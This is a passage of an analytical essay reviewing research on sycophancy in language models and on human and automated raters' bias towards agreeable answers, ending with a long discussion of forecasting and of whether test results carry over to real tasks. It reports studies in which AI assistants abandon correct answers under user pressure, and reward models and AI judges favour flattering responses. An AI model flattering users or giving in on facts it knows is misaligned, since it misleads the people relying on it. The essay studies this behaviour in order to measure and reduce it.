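Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of preference data. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and used these comparisons to predict which response people had chosen. The predictions were right for 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing, about the same accuracy as a large reward model, which is an AI model trained to predict people's preferences.

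Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people chose, though not always the best. The effect was small, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses. The analysis held truthfulness constant while agreement varied, so its result resembles an agreement gap. But it relied on GPT-4's labels for what was true, and nobody recorded what the raters believed.

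In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote messages in which a user stated one of 266 known misconceptions. One response agreed convincingly, another simply corrected the user, and a third corrected the user and explained why. The reward model used in training Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above the simple correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

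The crowd workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and nobody asked the workers whether they shared them. The researchers also chose each agreeing response as the best of 4,096 attempts, to imitate a very capable flatterer, so the responses were not equally well presented. The experiment therefore shows that raters can prefer a persuasive falsehood to a correction, which could happen even if they had no bias towards views they already hold.

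### Sorting preferences by whether the user was right

Agreeing with a user who is right is good advice, so a general preference for agreeable responses is weak evidence of bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took 41,783 examples from three preference data sets and sorted them by whether the user's claim was valid. Each example contained at least one claim by the user. An AI grader scored how far each response agreed with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation.

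The table shows how often the preferred response was more, equally or less agreeable than the rejected one. The margin is the "more" column minus the "less" column.

| Data set | Who chose | More | Equally | Less | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website that compares models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
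| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

HH-RLHF has a larger margin than Chatbot Arena only because it has fewer ties. When one response was more agreeable, people chose that one 59% of the time in both data sets, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. The next table gives the margins in percentage points for four kinds of claim.

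| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The clearest warning sign is in the bottom row. Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred responses that backed a user's invalid moral claim, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred those that did not. One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena voters were judging replies to their own messages, so they probably believed the claim. But Chatbot Arena also had the largest share of users who seemed unwilling to hear criticism, and the preference for agreement was stronger in such conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions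 may matter too, because Community Alignment annotators were asked to think more explicitly about values.

These margins can be split roughly into the two effects from the four-cell table. When the user's claim is valid, the more agreeable response is usually also the more correct one, so agreement and accuracy both raise its margin. When the claim is invalid, agreement still raises that margin but accuracy lowers it. The average of the two margins therefore estimates the effect of agreement, and half the difference between them estimates the effect of accuracy. The table gives both estimates for users who seemed open to criticism.

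| Data set | Margin, valid claims | Margin, invalid claims | Pull of agreement | Pull of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +13.9 | +6.7 | about 10 | about 4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +13.4 | −3.5 | about 5 | about 8 |
| Community Alignment | +3.2 | +4.1 | about 4 | about 0 |

On this estimate, accuracy mattered more than agreement to Chatbot Arena voters who were open to criticism, while agreement mattered more to the HH-RLHF crowd workers. The figures are rough, partly because the less agreeable response to a valid claim may be neutral instead of wrong, which would make accuracy seem to matter less than it did. Some groups may also be small, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported every group with more than 100 comparisons. With about 100 comparisons, a margin has a standard error of about 7 points, so margins as small as −2.3 or −3.5 may be due to chance.

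People also chose responses that wrongly agreed with the user more often than ones that wrongly contradicted the user, though a rater who cared only about correctness would have avoided both. When only one of the two responses wrongly agreed, by endorsing or failing to challenge a claim that needed correcting, Chatbot Arena voters chose it 55% of the time. When only one wrongly contradicted the user, they chose it 26% of the time. In HH-RLHF the figures were 58% and 41%.

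### How the claims were labelled and checked

All of these results depend on how the grader labelled the user's claims. The main grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, identified the claims in each message and labelled each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. For example, "The Great Wall of China is visible from space" is invalid, while "Remote work is more productive" is contested. If a message contained several claims, the researchers sorted it by the worst label.

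Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked the grader in two ways. First, three of them read 299 pairs of messages and responses, decided whether each response had wrongly agreed with the user, and discussed the cases they disagreed on. The grader matched the majority on 275 pairs (92%). In the other 24, the grader labelled the response as wrongful agreement and the majority did not. Second, five experts agreed on verdicts for 99 other examples, and the grader matched 92 of them.

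These checks tested the grader's final verdict on the response, not its validity labels. The 24 one-sided errors could also skew the comparison of the two mistakes. If the grader called some appropriate agreement wrongful, people would look more tolerant of flattery than they were.

AI graders matched one another less well than the main grader matched people. The researchers regraded many of the Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF pairs with two other models. Any two graders gave the same verdict on wrongful agreement for 71% to 78% of responses. They agreed on which of two responses was more agreeable, or that neither was, for only 54% to 61% of pairs. Even so, all three graders rated preferred responses as more agreeable on average in every data set, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

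A model's validity label is weaker evidence than a resolved outcome, mainly because the model may share the raters' mistakes. If it reproduces a misconception that the raters hold, it will label the claim valid and count their preference for agreement as good judgement. A traffic count or a replication result does not depend on what anyone expected. Moral claims are harder to check because no later event could show that one is invalid. The +23.4 point figure for Chatbot Arena therefore rests on labels that nobody could check against an outcome.

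Mislabelled claims can also hide good judgement. Suppose raters favour agreement by 14 points when the user's claim is valid and correction by 5 points when it is invalid. If a fifth of the claims labelled invalid were actually valid, the measured margin in favour of agreement on that group would be about −1 instead of −5 (0.2 × 14 − 0.8 × 5), and the raters would appear almost indifferent to whether invalid claims were corrected.

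### An accurate assistant that users liked less

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of an AI assistant that all used GPT-5.4-mini and differed only in their instructions. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, one was told to be mildly agreeable, and one was told to be strongly agreeable.

The researchers first had each version of the assistant answer factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer. At the end, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, the mildly agreeable version 44.7% and the strongly agreeable version 8.7%. All four scored between 53% and 55% on another test without any pressure, so the difference came from giving in to the user rather than from knowing less.

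Then 200 people each discussed three policy ideas with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, users of the accuracy-first version gave average ratings of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. They also rated it less respectful than users of the other versions rated theirs. Ratings of the strongly agreeable version, which had abandoned nearly all its correct answers, did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary version.

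Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different questions, as they acknowledge, so their results don't show that people prefer an assistant that gives them wrong answers. The factual questions had known answers, but no participant rated the assistant's replies to them. Participants discussed whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day working week should be standard and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. None of these questions has a correct answer, so the ratings cannot be sorted into the four cells, even though the researchers recorded each participant's opinion beforehand.

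The instructions that changed the assistant's willingness to disagree also changed its tone, so participants may have disliked how the accuracy-first version expressed disagreement more than the disagreement itself. Repeating the discussions on resolved questions, with the same tone in every version, would address both problems.

### How automated judges compare with people

Automated judges may favour agreeable responses more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" They had GPT-4o rewrite a response to each question so that it agreed excessively with the user. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to remove the flattery, so that both responses had been through the same process. Three people compared each pair, and the majority vote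 decided which response was preferred.

| Rater | Chose the more agreeable response |
|---|---|
| People | about 50% |
| Automated judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | about 75–85% |
| Reward models | close to the figure for people |

The reward models chose agreeable responses about as often as people did, but they often disagreed with people about individual pairs. A reward model can therefore match the average human preference and still reward flattery where people would not.

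The automated judges showed a large difference, but this does not measure whether they favour advice they already agree with. The agreeable responses sided with the user, whose opinion the judge may not have shared, so the experiment is closer to assigning the judge a belief than to testing one it holds unprompted. The opinions also concerned questions without known answers, and some of the added flattery was empty praise for asking a good question. The three judges date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

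A judge's instructions can also make it favour agreement even when agreement isn't a stated goal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write marking criteria for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness. The criteria for social harmony favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using a judge that followed each set of criteria. For comparison, they also trained it with criteria that favoured the opposite of each value.

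After training, the models wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average when the judge favoured the value, 36.9% when it favoured the opposite, and 37.9% when its criteria were neutral. Supportiveness made the largest difference, about 6 points. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage flattery. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased wrongful agreement and others reduced it. Every user claim in the test was invalid, so a model that contradicted every user would have got a perfect score. A fuller test would check whether judges that discourage flattery also train models to contradict people who are right.

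### Where in training sycophancy arises

If biased ratings were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic when companies train them on preference data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, instruction tuning then trains it on example answers, and preference training follows. Two of the models also had a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

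The table shows how often the models sided with a user's stated opinion when choosing between two options, where 50% would be neutral.

| Model | After pre-training | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

The models already tended to side with the user before preference training. Yang and colleagues also tested whether models abandoned correct answers under pressure and whether they flattered people who asked for personal advice. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 in the final stage of training.

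This is consistent with the finding that preference data contains a mild pull towards agreement. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied sycophantic answers, and for all three models, preferred responses in the preference data showed more of it than rejected ones. But instruction tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and its examples showed the pattern to a similar degree.

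Human preferences may still have had an indirect effect, because larger AI models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the instruction-tuning data. The three models tested are also far smaller than those most people use. At the least, the results mean that a model's sycophancy is poor evidence that the people who rated its answers were biased.

Sycophancy also depends on the text a model is given after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an imaginary user just before that user's message. This increased wrongful agreement by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

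### What the existing studies lack

A full test would record what raters believe, have them rate AI advice, and compare the ratings with resolved forecasts, replications or policy outcomes. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that did all three, but one may exist in psychology or medical journals, which the search did not cover. The table shows which of these steps each of the closest studies included.

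| Study | Rater's belief recorded | AI advice rated | Answer known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, preference data | No | Yes | No, GPT-4 judged truthfulness |
| Sharma and colleagues, misconceptions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | No | Yes | No, a model judged validity |
| Naveed and Fain | Yes | Yes | Not for the topics people discussed |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | No | Yes | No |

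Other studies recorded raters' beliefs but lacked a known answer. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, asked 804 people about their politics and had them rate an AI system's verdicts. In one story, the system found that a loan manager was unusually likely to reject mortgage requests from same-sex couples. People were more willing to act on verdicts that suited their politics, whatever their general attitude to AI. Their trust in the system followed the same pattern less consistently. The stories never revealed whether the official was really prejudiced, so the study could not show whose ratings were better.

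Two studies recorded people's beliefs and used questions with known answers, but measured how people used the advice rather than how they rated it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs, recorded before and after an AI recommendation. People who were already nearly certain hardly moved when the AI agreed with them and moved more when it disagreed. Someone who is almost certain has little room to become more so, so this does not mean they thought the contradicting advice was better.

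In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw an AI forecast and then gave a final one. They gave advice from a single AI system a weight of 0.55 or 0.65, depending on the system, so their final forecast was usually closer to the advice than to their first answer. One version of the analysis left out advice within five units of the first answer, which avoids dividing by a very small number but also removes the advice closest to what people already believed. *What's the Difference?* (2026) compares people's confidence, revisions and deliberation time when AI advice confirms their self-diagnoses and when it contradicts them.

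The experiment by Recchia and colleagues on law, surgery and Lojban came closer, since it included both participants' prior beliefs and questions with known answers. But the probabilities participants gave later reflected both their opinion of the advice and what they already thought, and the questions were not about forecasts, replications or policy outcomes.

The closest tests of whether automated judges favour answers they agree with are self-preference experiments that used known answers and controlled for the judges' ability. In these experiments, the judge had written the answer it agreed with, so a preference for its own style could look like agreement bias. Brown and colleagues avoided that problem by assigning the judge a belief about another agent's work. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly, but failed the agent anyway because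 a false note from an "expert" said the job had gone wrong. However, the belief that misled the judge came from its prompt.

Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. A forecasting experiment like the one in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* already has beliefs, advice and outcomes, so the researchers would only need to ask people how good each piece of advice was before revealing the result. Chatbot Arena could ask voters for their own answers to questions that will resolve within a few months, before showing them the two responses.

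## Whether the result carries over to questions that never resolve

A test on resolved questions matters mainly for what it implies about questions whose answers nobody can observe in time, or at all. Agreement bias would do little harm if the city could always wait for the traffic counts before judging a memo. But suppose the two officials also have to score a memo arguing that the city should plan for far fewer private cars over the next thirty years. No traffic count will settle that in time to help them, and an official who is fair to memos about the charge may be unfair to this one.

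### How the questions differ

The table compares the two kinds of question and gives the likely effect of each difference on the agreement gap.

| | Will the charge cut traffic by a tenth in two years? | Should the city plan for far fewer cars over thirty years? | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Horizon** | Two years | Decades | Larger |
| **Precision** | Written criteria | Open to interpretation | Unclear |
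| **Stakes** | Modest | Large for the city, small for the rater | Little |
| **Part played by values** | Small | Large | Larger, but not all of it bias |
| **Past feedback** | Some, from similar schemes | Almost none | Larger |
| **Raters' commitments** | Often moderate | Often strong | Larger |

The best evidence comes from Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments on feedback. People who learned the answers strongly preferred an accurate adviser to one who agreed with them, while people who did not learn the answers had no preference on average.

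There is also good evidence that people with stronger commitments are more biased. Koehler's participants favoured agreeable studies more when their beliefs were strong, but unbiased raters would do the same. Thaler also found a larger gap between agreeable and disagreeable material among stronger partisans, in a design where an unbiased person would show no gap.

The evidence on longer time horizons comes from forecasts instead of ratings. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, report that 34 people estimated in 1997 how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher estimates, and the correlation rose from 0.55 at 10 years to 0.68 at 25, 0.72 at 50 and 0.77 at 100. This suggests that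 people rely more on their general outlook as the horizon lengthens. But the sample was small, and forecasters had to round to the nearest 10%, which blurs differences between low short-range estimates and could produce some of the trend. The correlation with another general view, about whether power politics would continue to dominate the world, showed no steady trend.

A longer horizon should also make a sensible rater less sure of her beliefs, which would shrink her gap. If the official is as confident about the next thirty years as about the next two, more of her gap is probably bias.

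Vagueness could widen or shrink the gap. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be, and how much should we rely on them?* reports that many old long-range forecasts are too vague to check. Even a precise forecast can become uncheckable if nobody still collects the relevant statistics. Vagueness leaves raters more room to find fault with advice they dislike. Tetlock and colleagues describe how rival schools of thought can defend themselves against almost any result by asking whether they *must* believe an unwelcome finding but only whether they *can* believe a welcome one. But a vague memo may not clearly contradict anybody, which would shrink the gap.

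Higher stakes might not make raters more careful. Gentzkow and Shapiro mention an argument that psychological biases influence important decisions less, but in Zhang and Rand's experiment, much larger bonuses did not narrow the difference between advisers from the two parties. A rater also gains little personally from being accurate on strategic questions, however much is at stake for the city, because nobody will ever show that her score was wrong.

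The evidence on values is mixed. Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement more strongly when the user's claim was a contested moral one than when it was a valid factual one, but in the other two data sets the margins were about the same. Even if raters did favour agreement more on questions of value, part of that preference would not be bias. An official who cares more about quiet streets than easy parking may mark down a memo that assumes the opposite, and no outcome could show that her priorities are wrong.

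These effects cannot simply be added up to predict the gap on the thirty-year plan, because each was estimated on a different task with a different scale, and real strategic questions usually combine several of the differences.

### Advisers also change when nobody can check them

The rater is only half of the problem, because advisers have more reason to flatter when nobody will learn the truth. In the model by Gentzkow and Shapiro, an ordinary adviser who wants to seem accurate sometimes receives evidence against what the rater expects and reports the opposite. If the rater gives her expected answer a probability *p*, and the adviser's evidence is right with probability *q*, then with no chance of verification

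share of unwelcome evidence misreported = (2p − 1)(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

This rate is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%, for the official who is 70% sure that the charge will work and an adviser whose evidence is right 75% of the time. At that rate, as in the earlier example of flattery, ordinary advisers agree with her exactly as often as accurate ones do. Ordinary advisers would slant more if the rate were lower, because agreement would still improve their reputation, and less if it were higher, because disagreement would then be the better sign of accuracy.

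An adviser caught in a mistake can no longer pass as accurate, so the slant shrinks as verification becomes more likely and disappears above a threshold. The table extends the example, assuming that half of advisers are accurate, an ordinary adviser starts with no view on the charge, and an adviser's reward is proportional to how probable the official thinks it is that the adviser is accurate.

| Chance that the official learns the outcome | Unwelcome evidence misreported |
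|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 28% or more | None |

The threshold depends on what the adviser believes. If the adviser also starts out 70% sure that the charge will work, the threshold rises to about 61%. Such an adviser thinks unwelcome evidence has a 44% chance of being misleading, so reporting the opposite seems less risky.

Gentzkow and Shapiro expect little slant in reports on the weather, sport and share prices, and more in reports on foreign wars, tax policy and climate science. Some evidence fits this prediction. When weather forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. New York Times editors who predicted American football results from 1994 to 2000 showed no overall favouritism towards the two New York teams. Financial analysts' earnings forecasts are more optimistic when earnings are volatile and errors are therefore harder to detect.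 Several studies also found that these forecasts become less biased as the earnings announcement approaches.

Each of these has another possible explanation. People act on weather forecasts, so they may care more about accuracy there. Analysts may flatter companies to get private information from managers. The football result is harder to explain away, since local readers presumably enjoy seeing their team favoured.

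When answers are unavailable, only the advisers' behaviour changes in the model. Raters apply Bayes' rule correctly throughout, so this doesn't show that they become less fair. But the change in advisers' behaviour affects how much of a rater's agreement gap is justified. The official's 11-point gap is justified when advisers are honest, but on a topic that nobody can check, advisers would slant their advice enough to reduce the justified gap to zero. A test that uses honestly written memos could therefore make a rater look more reasonable than she would be with advisers who are trying to please her.

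### How question selection inflated overconfidence

Psychologists studying overconfidence have already argued at length about whether a bias measured on one set of questions exists on another. Overconfidence is the amount by which people's average confidence exceeds the share of questions they get right. In a typical experiment, people say which of two countries has the larger population and how sure they are, from 50% to 100%. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed 130 sets of results. In 35 of them, researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined group, such as all the countries in the world. In the other 95, they had picked the questions some other way or had not explained how they chose them.

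| | Selected questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Answers that were right | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |

People were equally confident on both kinds of question, but did worse on the selected ones. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) gives an example of how this can happen. Someone asked whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more people may remember that Atlanta has one of the world's busiest airports. Among the 50 largest American cities, that clue points to the right answer 60% of the time, so 60% confidence is reasonable. Here the clue misleads, because Baltimore was larger. A researcher who likes surprising answers will include too many such pairs, and people who reason sensibly will look overconfident.

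Critics replied that the random questions were easier, and that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared selected and random sets on which people got about 65% right. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and still 5 on the random ones. Selection seems to matter even at equal difficulty, although the comparison included only 12 random sets.

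The same thing could happen in a test of agreement bias. In the earlier model of how an unbiased rater judges an adviser, 73% confidence produces an agreement gap of about 13 points. If the rater is right on 72% of the random questions and 64% of the selected ones, her accuracy justifies a gap of about 12 points on the first set but only about 7 on the second. She would appear to have a bias of 1 point on the random questions and 6 on the selected ones, even though she used the same rule with the same confidence on both.

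Other results also depend on which questions are used. Dhami and colleagues describe a hindsight bias experiment in which 14 of 20 people overestimated what they would have known when the researcher selected the questions, compared with 3 of 20 when he drew them at random. Results can also differ between real and invented cases. When 18 San Diego judges set bail for imaginary defendants, three of the facts in the cases affected their decisions. In 105 real cases before five of the same judges, only one fact did. In another study, however, labour arbitrators gave much the same weight to the facts in real and invented disputes.

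Dhami and colleagues favour a remedy from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who complained that researchers sample people carefully and then generalise from whatever questions they happen to use. He wanted them to sample the questions as well. The city could follow his advice by listing every memo its officials scored in the past year and drawing some at random. Most of those memos would have no known answer, but the sample would show what share concerned distant events, depended on values or divided the officials.

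### Whether short-range accuracy lasts

Another way to test whether results carry over is to wait decades for forecasts to resolve. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead and became fully checkable only in 2022. Forecasters estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997, which borders would change. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some of them specialists in these subjects. The table shows average Brier scores across all horizons (lower is better).

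| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists kept their advantage on questions about nuclear weapons as the horizon lengthened, so some short-range skill did last. On questions about borders, they had no clear advantage at any horizon, and average error grew two and a half times as fast as it did on nuclear weapons. Expertise may therefore help with one kind of long-range question but not another.

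The specialists' advantage deserves limited weight. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Long-range scores also depend heavily on a few events. Specialists gave nuclear war a lower probability than the others did, and scored better because none happened. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 on that question and the others 0.73 (lower is better), which would have reversed the ranking.

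The specialists' judgements also differed less from the others' at the longest horizons. The specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 10 years at 5%, while the others put it at 13%. For 100 years, the figures were 40% and 42%. A good record on short-range questions is little help in choosing between long-range views if the people with the best records hold much the same views as everyone else.

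A larger project, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, had a similar result. It collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts on threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Participants' accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risks by 2100.

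This shows only that accurate forecasters did not share a distinctive view of the distant future. Short-range accuracy may still predict long-range accuracy, because nobody yet knows whose long-range estimates were right. Participants also differed little in skill, with a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but on four tests of AI progress, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. A rater's record on one subject may therefore not carry over to another, even over the same time horizon.

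Both projects measured how well people forecast but did not measure how fairly they rate other people's advice. A poor forecaster could still give equal credit to good arguments on each side. The results are relevant to agreement bias mainly because of confidence. If a rater's accuracy falls faster than her confidence as she forecasts further ahead, she will show more agreement bias, even if her ratings stay the same.

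### Adjusting for a different mix of questions

If the test and the real task contain the same kinds of question in different proportions, a researcher can reweight the results. For example, if raters have an agreement gap of 5 points on mild questions and 20 on contentious ones, the researcher can average the two gaps, weighting each by how common that kind of question is in the real task.

| | Mild questions | Contentious questions | Average gap |
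|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 70% | 30% | 9.5 points |
| Real task | 10% | 90% | 18.5 points |

The first average is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5, and the second is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.5. A researcher who reported only the first would understate the problem by about half.

The accuracy effect needs the same adjustment. Suppose it is 30 points on mild questions and 15 on contentious ones, so it averages 25.5 in the test and 16.5 in the real task. If raters are right half the time, then by the earlier formula an honest adviser has to be right 69% of the time to match a flatterer in the test. In the real task, the honest adviser would have to be right more than 100% of the time, which is impossible. Raters who seemed to reward accuracy in the test would therefore reward flattery in the real task.

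Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the test has 300 questions and plenty of raters, and the gap has a standard deviation of 25 points within each kind of question. The margin of error is about 2.8 points for the test average and 4.7 for the reweighted one, because 90 contentious questions now carry nine-tenths of the weight. A researcher who knows the real mix in advance should include more of the common kinds in the test.

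The method also assumes that contentious questions in the test resemble those at work. A two-year forecast about the charge and a thirty-year plan may both be contentious, but the gap could easily be larger for the plan.

Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of question that the test left out. Suppose that 40% of the real questions depend on values and the test had none of these. If the other 60% are in the same mix as before, their gap of 18.5 points contributes 11.1 points to the average (0.6 × 18.5). If the gap on the missing kind could be anything from 0 to 100 points, it contributes between 0 and 40. The overall gap is then between about 11 and 51 points.

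Testing more mild and contentious questions would make the 11.1 more precise but would not narrow the 40-point range. A researcher could narrow it by assuming that the gap on the missing questions is at least 5 points, as on mild ones, and at most 40, twice the gap on contentious ones. That gives an overall gap of between 13 and 27 points, but the extra precision comes from the assumption, not from data. The 40-point range also assumes that the gap cannot be negative, but raters who suspect flattery may well prefer advice that contradicts them. Allowing for a negative gap would widen the range.

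### Ways to narrow the doubt

A researcher can measure the agreement gap on questions that never resolve by using raters on both sides. Suppose every rater reads both memos on a yes-or-no question. Raters whose belief is right favour the memo they agree with by the agreement gap plus the accuracy effect, while raters whose belief is wrong favour theirs by the gap minus the accuracy effect. Averaging the two sides cancels the accuracy effect and leaves the gap, so the researcher doesn't need to know which side is right.

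A researcher can put strategic questions in the same test as resolvable ones and compare, for each kind, how strongly raters favour advice they already agree with. Raters should not know which questions will resolve, or they may take more care over those. This is difficult to hide, because a deadline and a named source of figures make a resolvable question easy to recognise. The researcher could write both kinds in the same form, for example by asking whether a thirty-year plan would leave average journey times at least a tenth shorter in 2060, but that would make the strategic questions more precise than they usually are.

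This comparison would replace the range of 0 to 100 points with a measurement. But without gold labels, nobody can compute the accuracy effect, or tell whether raters respond more to agreement or to correctness, or which raters have good reason to trust their beliefs. The averaging also does not solve the earlier problem of telling bias from inability. On questions of value, there may be no correct answer.

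The researcher can isolate one of the differences, whether raters expect feedback, by telling a random half of them that they will see how the memos turned out and the other half that they never will. If the gap is 10 points in the first group and 16 in the second, a test in which raters expect to learn the outcomes understates the gap at work by about 6 points. Because the questions have known answers, the researcher can check the accuracy effect too. The experiment costs little to run, but it cannot reproduce a career spent on questions that never resolve.

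Questions that take five or ten years to resolve are closer to the real task. A researcher can collect ratings on quick and slow questions at the same time, use the quick ones to predict the gap on the slow ones, and publish the prediction before the slow answers arrive. A successful prediction would be good evidence that the results carry over to longer horizons. But slow questions still need written criteria, so they could not test whether the results hold for vague ones. If an AI company were testing an automated judge, it would probably also have replaced that judge before the answers arrived.

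Some strategic questions have parts that resolve sooner. The thirty-year plan depends partly on whether the charge cuts traffic, whether more people take the bus and whether shops in the centre lose customers. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for such parts with 22 forecasters and experts. Participants concerned about AI put the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they searched for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their beliefs the most.

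Resolving even a well-chosen part of a larger question may settle little of the whole. Suppose a sceptic puts a risk at 0.12% and gives some warning sign a 10% chance of appearing by 2030. If the sign appears, her estimate of the risk can rise to at most 1.2%, because a 10% chance of a 1.2% risk already accounts for the full 0.12%. Most of her disagreement with someone who puts the risk at 20% would remain. Raters may also judge each part of a plan fairly but still let their preferences decide how much weight each part gets.

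The trend of the gap with horizon can't be extrapolated reliably to much longer horizons. Suppose the gap is 8 points for questions that resolve in one year, 10 for two years and 12 for four years. If it rises by 2 points each time the horizon doubles, it will be 18 points at 32 years. If it rises by a constant amount each year, it will be about 48. Both patterns fit all three measurements to within half a point, so the data don't show which is right. The trend may also depend on the subject, as it did for the forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders. Still, a gap that grows steadily over four years is a good reason not to apply the average gap to questions with a thirty-year horizon.

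### Why failing reveals more than passing

Despite these doubts, there is a good case for testing raters on resolved questions. It is easier to be fair on these questions because they are precise, involve fewer values and often lead raters to expect that their judgement will be checked. If an official still favours wrong advice she agrees with over correct advice she disagrees with, there is little reason to trust her on questions that lack all of these aids.

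Passing is weaker evidence than failing because an official may be fair only when those aids are present. Suppose half of a city's officials would rate strategic memos fairly, and that 95% of the fair officials and 60% of the unfair ones pass a test for agreement bias on resolved questions. The chance that an official is fair on strategic memos then rises from 50% to 61% if they pass and falls to 11% if they fail.

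That argument assumes that few fair raters fail. If the test contains too many misleading questions, like the one about Atlanta and Baltimore, sensible raters may fail it. Short tests and unfamiliar subjects could have the same effect. If only 70% of the fair officials and 50% of the unfair ones passed, an official who failed would still have a 38% chance of being fair. Someone could also be careless about small factual questions but take great care over a plan that will shape the city, although there is little evidence that higher stakes reduce bias.

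Failure is more informative when conditions are favourable, as the long-range forecasts show. Tetlock and colleagues made the task easier by choosing subjects that change slowly, so the specialists' success on nuclear weapons shows only that long-range skill is possible. Border specialists' failure to beat non-specialists is harder to blame on the difficulty of the task, though there were only nine border specialists.

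A researcher can make passing the test more informative by using questions closer to the ones raters face at work, such as long-range forecasts on subjects that divide them. If half the officials were fair, and such a test passed 95% of the fair ones but only 30% of the unfair ones, an official who passed would have a 76% chance of being fair.
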